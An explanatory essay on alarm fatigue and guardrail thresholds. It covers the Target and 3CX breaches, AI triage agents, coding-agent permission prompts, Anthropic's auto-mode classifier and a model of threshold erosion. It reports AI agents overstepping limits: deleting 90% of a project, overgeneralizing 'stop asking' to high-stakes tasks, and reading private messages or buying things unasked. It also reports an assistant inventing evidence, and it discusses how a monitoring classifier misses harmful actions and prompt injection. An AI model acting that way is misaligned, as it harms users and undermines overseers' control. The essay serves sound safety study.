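In late 2013, thieves stole data on about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack. The thieves got into the network on November 12, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On November 30 they installed software to move the card data out, and a malware detector made by FireEye raised an urgent alert. They began moving the data out on December 2, and the detector raised more alerts when they updated their software around midnight that night. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12.

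The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, so stopping the thieves depended on a person acting on the alert. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automatic actions that might interrupt the business, because their tools raise so many false alarms. False alarms can thus weaken a defense even before anyone tires of them, because security teams leave the tool in report-only mode.

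It is much less clear that alarm fatigue explains why nobody did. The Senate staff, who relied on press coverage and outside analyses, call it only "possible" that employees took the alert for a false positive, if the system often raised alarms. Their report does not give the number of earlier false alarms. Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan, described the workload in his written testimony to the same committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2014). Software narrowed more than a billion logged activities a day to a few hundred events for the SOC to review. That is a far lighter load than the tens of thousands of alerts at the measured center.

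Mulligan also testified that security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes a spokeswoman as saying the team decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up." If so, the team saw the evidence and misjudged it. The alert may not have helped, since it had only the generic name "malware.binary." Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they have little respect for alerts that don't show why they fired.

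### 3CX, 2023: a real detection that looked like the usual mistake

The person in charge at 3CX, a maker of internet phone software, said openly that earlier false alarms had affected his response to alerts about the company's desktop app. On March 22, 2023, a customer asked on the company's forum whether anyone else was getting threat alerts about the app from SentinelOne, a security product. Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* reports that the company did nothing for a week. Then the security firm CrowdStrike revealed that the app carried malicious code, which researchers linked to North Korean hackers.

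In CyberScoop's *'They outsmarted us.' 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, chief executive Nick Galea said security products had flagged the company's app "quite frequently" before, so "we didn't take it that seriously." He gave The Register a more favorable account, which Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces. He denied ignoring the alerts and said the company had checked the app twice, a few days apart, on VirusTotal, a website that runs a file past many antivirus engines. Both checks came back clean.

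The two accounts are compatible, because people who expect a false alarm may still check but will probably settle for a quick check that confirms what they expect. A clean antivirus scan is poor evidence against malware that nobody has catalogued yet. CyberScoop reports that the infected Mac installer also had a valid 3CX signature and that Apple had scanned it and found no malware. A customer who had excluded the app by name or signature would have let the infected version through.

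3CX told customers that antivirus products had in many cases uninstalled the app, and that the vast majority of systems with the malicious files were never infected. The company did not say how many of the infected systems it could have protected by acting a week earlier.

Galea was judging complaints about his own product and had good reason to hope the alerts were wrong, unlike an analyst worn down by a long queue. His case is therefore weaker evidence about fatigue in SOCs, but more relevant to guardrails that providers adjust after complaints. A person who reports a false alarm can be sincere, know the product better than anyone, and still be mistaken. A provider that treats every such report as proof of a false alarm will sometimes loosen its guardrail after a correct detection.

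3CX has since opened a forum section called *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers can post such alerts and staff promise to take them up with the security company that issued them.

### When an AI system closes the alert

Since 2025, security companies have increasingly handed triage to AI agents built on large language models. The agent receives an alert, searches the logs for evidence and reaches a verdict. UnderDefense (2026), which sells such a service, says the service automatically closes at least 95% of investigations as false positives and brings in a human for the rest.

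A triage agent can examine every alert without getting tired, which removes part of the old problem. But it then acts as a second guardrail behind the detection rules, and it also misses some attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which introduces a test for such agents, warns that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack the agent dismisses can go ahead undetected. It also concludes that existing automated approaches do not reliably keep both missed attacks and needless escalations low.

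*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well models sort true alerts from false ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, dismissed 2 of 50 real attacks in one set of alerts and 1 of 5 in another. It correctly dismissed all 80 false alerts across the two sets. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also dismissed 1 of the 5 real attacks in the second set, and it mistook 3 of that set's 30 false alerts for real attacks.

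A SOC might receive 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real. At that volume, a system that wrongly closes 4% of real alerts, as GPT-5 did in the larger set, would dismiss one every two or three days. At 20%, the rate in the smaller set, it would dismiss two a day. An attack often sets off several alerts, as at Target, so dismissing one does not always mean missing the attack. The perfect score on false alerts covered 80 cases, which, by the rule of thumb from the hospital trials, does not rule out an error rate of almost 4%. That rate would send nearly 4,000 harmless alerts a day to human analysts.

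Other systems err on the side of caution. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini, the best of the models at spotting malicious cases, rated every harmless case "uncertain." It would have passed every false alarm to analysts and saved them little work. The test covered only one attack scenario.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security operations center, found seven tickets on which the assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts. In all seven, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant. A computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Data-stealing malware also uses such sites, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one such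 program as background. The assistant mistook that page for evidence about the computer. In the other six cases, the analysts may still have been right, because a verdict can depend on local facts that the assistant did not have. On 12 tickets, analysts had to add details about the device, the user or the data by hand.

The assistant also once cited a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in its tools' output, and an analyst caught the error. Inventing evidence that a file is safe would be more dangerous. 3CX did run a VirusTotal scan, but Elastic, which sells security software, warns that a model can declare a malicious file clean by describing a VirusTotal result without running the check.

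Security teams will struggle to learn from ordinary operation how often automated triage closes real attacks. In the example with the 4% error rate, a reviewer would have to recheck about 250,000 alerts to find one wrong closure. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of their 87 core studies included evidence from real operations, and that most of the field relies on public test data or simulations.

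Alahmadi and colleagues also recommend feeding analysts' verdicts back into machine-learning detectors, so that the detectors stop raising benign triggers that an organization does not care about. This could remove many unwanted alerts, but the detectors would learn the analysts' mistakes along with their knowledge. If such a detector had learned from 3CX's verdict in March 2023, it would have counted a real attack as a false positive and become less likely to flag the same app again.

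## What happens when users must approve an AI agent's actions

Security teams employ people to review alerts, but a coding agent's permission requests go to the programmer who wants the task finished. That programmer can often stop similar requests from appearing with one click. Users approve nearly everything, and the largest experiment so far suggests that most would approve even a plainly dangerous command.

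### Prompts, allow-rules and bypass modes

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The software around the model carries out the action, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. A permission prompt pauses the loop until the user approves or rejects the proposed action. How well the prompt protects the user depends on how carefully the user reads it.

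Coding agents differ in which actions they ask users to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing files in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Most also had built-in rules about which shell commands to allow, refuse or ask about.

A user who tires of the prompts can add an allow-rule, which lets the agent take a certain kind of action without asking. A rule can be narrow, such as permission to run one code formatter, or broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. Users can also start the agent in a bypass mode, which turns off all the prompts. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safer, but Anthropic notes that the user must configure it for each new capability.

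An allow-rule is a form of suppression, like the exclusions that security teams write, and users can easily grant too much. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in one file. Codex displayed a dense script and offered to stop asking about the editing command inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such designs, warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

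Many people choose "always allow" to get on with their work. Of the 16 users of AI agents questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used the option simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The paper proposes keeping the button but limiting each approval to a specific boundary instead of the whole tool.

### What users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. Neither post explains the difference. Users could have become less careful, or the agent could now be proposing fewer bad commands.

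A high approval rate is as hard to interpret as a high override rate in a hospital. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' response to Claude's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. So users don't click "yes" to everything. But people often reject a plan because they want the task done differently, so the contrast doesn't show that they should be rejecting more commands.

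The data on settings are stronger evidence, because a user who has turned the prompts off cannot be reading them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have essentially equivalent rules, such as permission to run any Python program. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. In either case, at least about half of the people who wrote a rule had let the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

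Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These reports cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because people rarely post about sessions in which an agent ran without approval and nothing went wrong.

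The reports suggest that users often find out about a miss. Among reports that made clear whether the user noticed the harm immediately, the user did so in 83% of cases. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed, and a stolen password is harder to notice than missing files. Still, a user whose files disappear can complain as strongly as one who gets too many prompts, whereas a chatbot user who got help with a fraud is unlikely to complain.

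Programmers admit to some of this inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

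In the same survey, about 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, much as the Philadelphia nurses responded faster to lethal-rhythm alarms. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, though.

Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The sample was not random, but the results cast doubt on the idea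 that warning people about the danger will make them read the prompts.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires showing them a request they should reject. Anthropic did this in a study published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior was of interest. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

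Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic built to replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six that it allowed. These counts imply that both allowed 110 commands, and that requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is better evidence of alarm fatigue than any approval rate, because the testers should have rejected every command counted.

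However, about 83% of the testers approved the command even early in the session, so fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason for the failure. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have recognized the danger or cared about files that weren't theirs. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the vendor did not, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

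The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Programmers protecting their own work have more to lose than paid testers and might read more closely. But people tend to make an effort when they know someone is evaluating them, and real users probably see a clearly dangerous command much less often than once a session, so they have less reason to expect one.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default, which lets the agent work longer without pausing. It also gave no false-alarm rate for this study, which makes the catch rate hard to judge, since a guardrail that blocked every command would have caught 100%. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better solution in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog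 post named after Anthropic's. But he points to the 11% of commands that it let through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim to have largely stopped prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work where a mistake could do serious damage.

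### Tired reviewers, or better code?

People also review the code that agents write, usually with more time and a clearer view of the change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects on GitHub over seven months in 2025. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these changes, and divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

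This looks like habituation, but the same thing would happen if the agents had improved and the reviewers had noticed. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025. Yu and colleagues ran several checks to distinguish the two explanations.

The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose. So reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But better agents could also explain why only the rate for agents' code rose. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, which suggests that the later ones were not simply easier to review, although a change can get better without getting shorter.

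A stronger check separated the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. If better agents were the cause, approval should have risen with the date for new and experienced reviewers alike. In statistical models fitted separately to 343 reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. This somewhat favors habituation, but the date and the number of past reviews rise together for any one reviewer, and half of the 400 reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews, so many of the models had little data. Reviewers may also learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, in which case the code would improve with their experience.

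The drop in comments is also inconclusive. It was largest among the reviewers whose approval rose most, which Yu and colleagues interpret as declining inspection, but reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this mostly measures how long changes waited, not how long reviewers spent reading them.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation but concede that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so their study shows that people approve more as they gain experience but not whether they are wrong to. Some evidence supports the more charitable explanation. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. People who had stopped paying attention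 would not interrupt more. The experienced users seem to have stopped checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

### Rules written in advance

If people judge badly during a task, they might do better by setting rules beforehand, when they are fresh. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks they had set, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

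One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

Written rules gave the weakest protection. People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while those who wrote rules blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points. Rule-writers also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

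Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when each action came up, which they were trying to avoid, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "never" there would have blocked all the overreach and nothing useful, though participants could not have known that in advance.

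Fatigue alone does not easily explain this result. The rule-writers saw about 11 prompts, while the people asked to approve every action saw about 18, yet the rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for the other group. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data cannot show why they approved more. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some people later for the rules group alone. Some of the overreach was mild, too. All 31 rule-writers asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and many may have welcomed the offer.

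### Assistants that learn from past approvals

An assistant that learned what a user usually allows could answer many prompts itself. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, describes a system that does this for requests to share personal data. The researchers asked 203 people to train an imaginary assistant by saying what it could share with which tool, and whether it should remember the answer. Their system gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with confident predictions based on people who decided similarly.

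The assistant predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. People allowed sharing in 69% of the test decisions, so a system that always allowed it would have scored 69%. The more worrying mistake is sharing something the user would have refused to share, which the assistant did in 15.2% of the cases where the user would have refused. When it answered only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the requests to the user.

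Those scores measure agreement with the user, who may have been wrong. Participants often let tools have data that the task did not need, and they did this much more often than they withheld necessary data. When they mistakenly believed that data was needed, they shared it 78% of the time. An assistant that copies people's choices would copy these mistakes too, so it would be too permissive from the first day, before anyone had tired of approving its requests.

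In everyday use, fatigue would make approvals a less reliable guide to what users want. People interviewed by Salerno and colleagues clicked through familiar prompts and skipped review when a deadline was close, so a run of approvals may reflect habit or hurry rather than preference. The researchers advise against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. Refusals are ambiguous too. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

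An agent can draw too broad a lesson even from a clear instruction. *The Memory Trap* (2026) began with 20 minor coding tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent saved a note about this. It then received tasks with much higher stakes, in which it should have asked the user or checked something before acting. The study found that agents overgeneralize from such harmless exchanges. This is a clear case of threshold erosion, since the user agreed only to skip the questions about trivial things.

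Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if a company counts approvals from tired users as successes when it trains its next model, the model may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Their position paper argues that this feedback loop is possible but does not measure it.

### When asking more often protects less

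If every question uses up some of the user's attention, there may be a point beyond which more questions make the agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests that the reviewer has already handled:

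r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review without making mistakes. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

Suppose an agent proposes 125 actions and 10 are dangerous. A selective guard sends the reviewer 25 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer stops all eight. A cautious guard sends all 125. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly among them, the reviewer stops about 48%, or about five. Fewer dangerous actions therefore run under the selective guard (two, compared with about five), even though no one reviews those two.

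Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labeled agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The guard classified them poorly, which is why so many dangerous actions got through at every setting.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
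| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption, not a measurement in people. A reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything, and one who tired slowly enough might too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies with its own fatigue model and found that their ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain.

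Anthropic's tester study offers a rough check on the curve. Testers' detection fell by about 70% after 50 or more prompts, which is within the range that Turan's formula gives for the two smaller capacities. But testers started at about 17% detection, whereas the curve starts at 100%. Multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 doesn't change the safest share of actions to send to the reviewer, because the reviewer can only stop actions they see. But in the table's best case, it reduces the share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops from 78% to about 13%. If real users resemble the testers, choosing the right number of prompts matters much less than having something other than the user to stop dangerous commands.

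Whether fewer approval requests would make a product safer depends on how quickly its users tire of them. A company that has not measured this cannot know whether it asks too often or too rarely.

### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode, Anthropic's answer to the problem, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14, 2026. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

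Many actions never reach the classifier, including reading and searching files and editing files inside the project, where the user can usually see and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow allow-rule covers them. Auto mode sets aside the broad rules that tired users had created, such as permission to run any Python program, because those would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

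The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

The slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the quick first stage flags, cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. An agent that takes 500 checked actions in a day would have about two needlessly blocked instead of 42. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

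In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, without intending to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer can make the same mistake, but users know what they meant. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action. The tester study suggests that few people do.

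*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. Its tasks were designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On artificial examples that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack auto mode, misses fell from 12% to 7%. The extra information should help the classifier tell harmful actions from acceptable ones, but Anthropic did not report what happened to false alarms, so part of the gain could have come from a stricter threshold.

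Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. These prompts are rarer and more likely to matter, in line with the recommendation from Turan's model, but nobody has shown that users read them more carefully. Users can also leave auto mode to run actions that the classifier blocks, including the few kinds that Anthropic designed it never to approve, such as sending secrets outside.

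Replacing the approval prompts with a classifier also changes who can loosen the guardrail. A programmer who writes a careless allow-rule mostly endangers their own work. Anthropic sets the classifier's threshold and asks users to report auto mode's mistakes. A change made in response to those reports affects everyone who uses auto mode.

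## Where a threshold settles when complaints move it

Suppose a provider raises its threshold a little after each complaint about a false alarm and lowers it a little each time someone discovers a miss. As the guardrail loosens, users have fewer false alarms to complain about, and there are more misses to discover. At some point the increases and decreases balance, and the threshold stops moving. A simple model, with reporting rates and weights invented for illustration, shows where this happens.

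### The rule and its resting point

Each day, the provider changes the threshold by

change = step × (a × false alarms − b × misses)

Here a is the share of false alarms that bring a complaint, multiplied by the weight the provider gives each complaint. Likewise, b is the share of misses that come to light, multiplied by the weight of each known miss. The threshold rests where

a × false alarms = b × misses

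When the threshold is below this point, complaints outweigh known misses and push it up, and when it is above, known misses push it back down. The size of the step affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it settles.

The service in the worked example receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Harmless requests score 0 on average, and harmful ones score 2. If 1% of false alarms lead to a complaint, 5% of misses are discovered, and every report counts the same, the threshold settles at about 2.7. At that threshold, there are about 38 complaints and 38 discovered misses a day, and 75% of the harmful requests get through.

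| Reports and weights | Threshold settles at | False alarms a day | Misses a day, out of 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of false alarms and 5% of misses reported, equal weights | 2.67 | 3,750 | 750 |
| Same reports, but a known miss counts 100 times as much | 1.23 | 110,000 | 220 |
| A known miss counts 100 times as much, but only 0.1% of misses come to light | 2.47 | 6,800 | 680 |
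| Every error of both kinds reported, equal weights | 3.13 | 870 | 870 |
| As in the top row, with a better classifier (harmful average of 3) | 2.85 | 2,200 | 440 |
| No miss ever comes to light | Never settles | Falls toward 0 | Rises toward 1,000 |

If the provider in the top row started with a threshold of 1, its misses would rise from 159 to 750 a day without anyone deciding to accept the increase, which is threshold erosion. If it started at 4, the same rule would tighten the guardrail.

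The top row is so loose because harmful requests are rare and a missed one counts no more than an interruption. Hidden misses are not the cause, since a miss there is five times as likely to come to light as a false alarm is to bring a complaint. If every error were reported, even more harmful requests would get through, 87% of them. Giving each known miss 100 times the weight cuts that share to 22% if enough misses come to light, but if only 1 in 1,000 does, the share goes back up to 68%.

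A better classifier would cut misses from 750 to about 370 if the threshold stayed at 2.67. But with fewer misses discovered, complaints outweigh them, and the provider raises the threshold until misses reach 440, losing part of the improvement.

If no one ever discovers a miss, b is zero and nothing pushes the threshold down. It keeps rising, but more and more slowly as the complaints that drive it become rarer. When it reaches 4, there are about 32 false alarms a day and one complaint every three days, and 98% of harmful requests get through.

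Even a provider that heard of every error and weighted it correctly might not end up with the best threshold. The rule balances the total harm from misses against the total harm from false alarms, whereas the best threshold depends on how the next small change would affect each. At 2.67, raising the threshold slightly removes about 35 false alarms for each extra miss, so 2.67 is too loose if a miss is more than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule can also be too strict. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, such a provider's threshold settles at 1.75. The best threshold would be 2.15, where a small increase removes exactly 100 false alarms per extra miss.

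### The same rule in psychology and statistics

Psychologists use rules like this to measure how faint a sound or light a person can detect. In a staircase procedure, the experimenter makes the signal weaker after a correct answer and stronger after a wrong one. With equal steps, the signal settles at the level where the person is right half the time. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, showed that unequal steps can make it settle at any other level. If the signal goes down one step after each correct answer and up three after each wrong one, it settles where the person is right 75% of the time, because three correct answers cancel out one wrong answer. The ratio of the step sizes determines where the signal settles, just as the ratio of b to a determines where a guardrail settles.

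In Kaernbach's simulations, very small steps often left a short test far from its target, while large ones made the signal wander around the target. Similarly, if a provider makes small adjustments, its threshold may still be climbing long after launch, so a year of slow loosening does not show whether the loosening will soon stop or go on forever.

The same idea appears in models of how people and animals learn to tell signals apart. *A note on learning signal detection* (1962) showed that a detector that corrects its threshold after errors can reach the point where false alarms and misses are equally likely. This matches the row of the table in which the provider hears of every error and weights them equally. In *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) note that such learners can end up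 giving each answer about as often as it is correct. The guardrail in that row also does this, flagging 1,000 requests a day, exactly as many as are harmful, but 870 of the flagged requests are harmless.

Koß and colleagues also point out that such a threshold keeps fluctuating around the level where the average step is zero. A learner that adjusts only after *correct* answers has no such level, because each success makes the same answer more likely next time, until the learner gives only that answer. A provider would be in the same position if it treated every answer that drew no complaint as proof that its guardrail could safely allow more.

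Statisticians use almost the same update to keep a prediction system's error rate at a chosen level. In online conformal prediction, a system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It widens later sets after the right answer falls outside the set, and narrows them slightly after a success. With a target error rate of 10%, each failure moves the threshold nine times as far as a success. The error rate approaches 10% in the long run even if an adversary chooses the cases, provided the system always learns whether it was right.

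*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when some of those reports are false. If equal numbers of successes and failures are misreported, their effects on the average error rate largely cancel, but an imbalance shifts the point where the threshold settles. In a test on images, every report had the same chance of being wrong, but successes outnumbered failures by about nine to one, so most false reports turned a success into a failure and the sets became much too wide. Even unbiased reporting mistakes can therefore push a threshold in one direction when one outcome is much more common.

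### A quiet year, then a scandal

So far, 5% of each day's misses have come to light the same day. But harm from an AI system may surface in bulk, such as when an investigation uncovers a large fraud. Suppose the same 5% of misses come to light in a single scandal each year. Reports still count equally, and each one moves the threshold by 0.0001, so 100 complaints raise it by 0.01.

After a few years, the threshold follows a regular cycle. It climbs to about 3.1 over the year, where 87% of harmful requests get through. Then the scandal reveals some 14,000 misses, and the threshold drops to about 1.7 in a day. The share of harmful requests that get through falls to 39%, but false alarms jump from about 860 a day to 44,000, and complaints rise from 9 a day to about 440. The complaints undo half of the tightening within about six weeks. Within three months the threshold is back above 2.67, where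 it would have settled with steady reports, and it stays above it for the other nine months.

The provider's records look best on the day before the scandal, when complaints are at their lowest and no miss has come to light for almost a year. The guardrail is also at its loosest then, so recent reports are a misleading way to judge it.

Over the year, 78% of harmful requests get through, slightly more than the 75% with steady reports. The delay changes people's experience more than it changes this total. Users get a sudden wave of false alarms, and the provider may conclude that it overreacted, because the complaints arrive immediately and the next scandal is a year away.

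### What a blocking guardrail never finds out

In the model, the provider hears about errors unevenly because its own decisions determine what it can learn. Researchers call a basic version of this problem apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) describe a worker in a packing plant who has to pick out bad apples by their appearance. Biting into an apple shows whether it is bad but makes it unsellable, and the worker does not find out whether the untasted apples are bad. Similarly, a credit card company that lets a payment through without investigating does not immediately learn whether it was fraudulent.

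A guardrail that blocks requests leaves its provider with the following evidence.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The user notices and may complain | The user notices and may also complain |
| Allowed | Nobody reports anything | Usually nobody reports anything, unless a victim, investigator or researcher traces the harm |

A complaint about a blocked request shows that the user wanted an answer, but not that the request was harmless. The provider can read the request and judge it, but cannot see what the user would have done with the answer. The absence of a complaint about an allowed request is even less informative, because harmless requests and nearly all harmful ones draw no complaints once they are allowed.

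Spam filters have the opposite bias. Users see the junk that gets through and can report it, but they may never see a good message sent to the spam folder. A spam filter that learns only from users' reports therefore tends to get feedback on its misses, while a chatbot's guardrail tends to get feedback on its false alarms. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that such feedback can cripple learning methods that adjust only after a known mistake, such as the rule in the model.

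Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, introduced the problem and showed how to adapt ordinary learning methods to it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, worked out how the missing feedback affects the number of mistakes when some rule available to the learner fits every case. With full feedback, the number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow with the square root of the number of decisions. In that case, a hundred times as many decisions bring about ten times as many mistakes, so the error rate still falls.

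To do this well, the learner must taste some apples that look fine, just to find out about them. For a guardrail, this would mean checking a sample of the allowed requests. A provider that only waits for reports does not check such a sample, so the encouraging results do not apply to it.

How the provider records silence also matters. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose the order of its cases and that records a star, not "correct," when it gets no feedback. Under the rule in the model, by contrast, a miss that nobody reports adds nothing to b × misses, so it counts the same as a harmless request.

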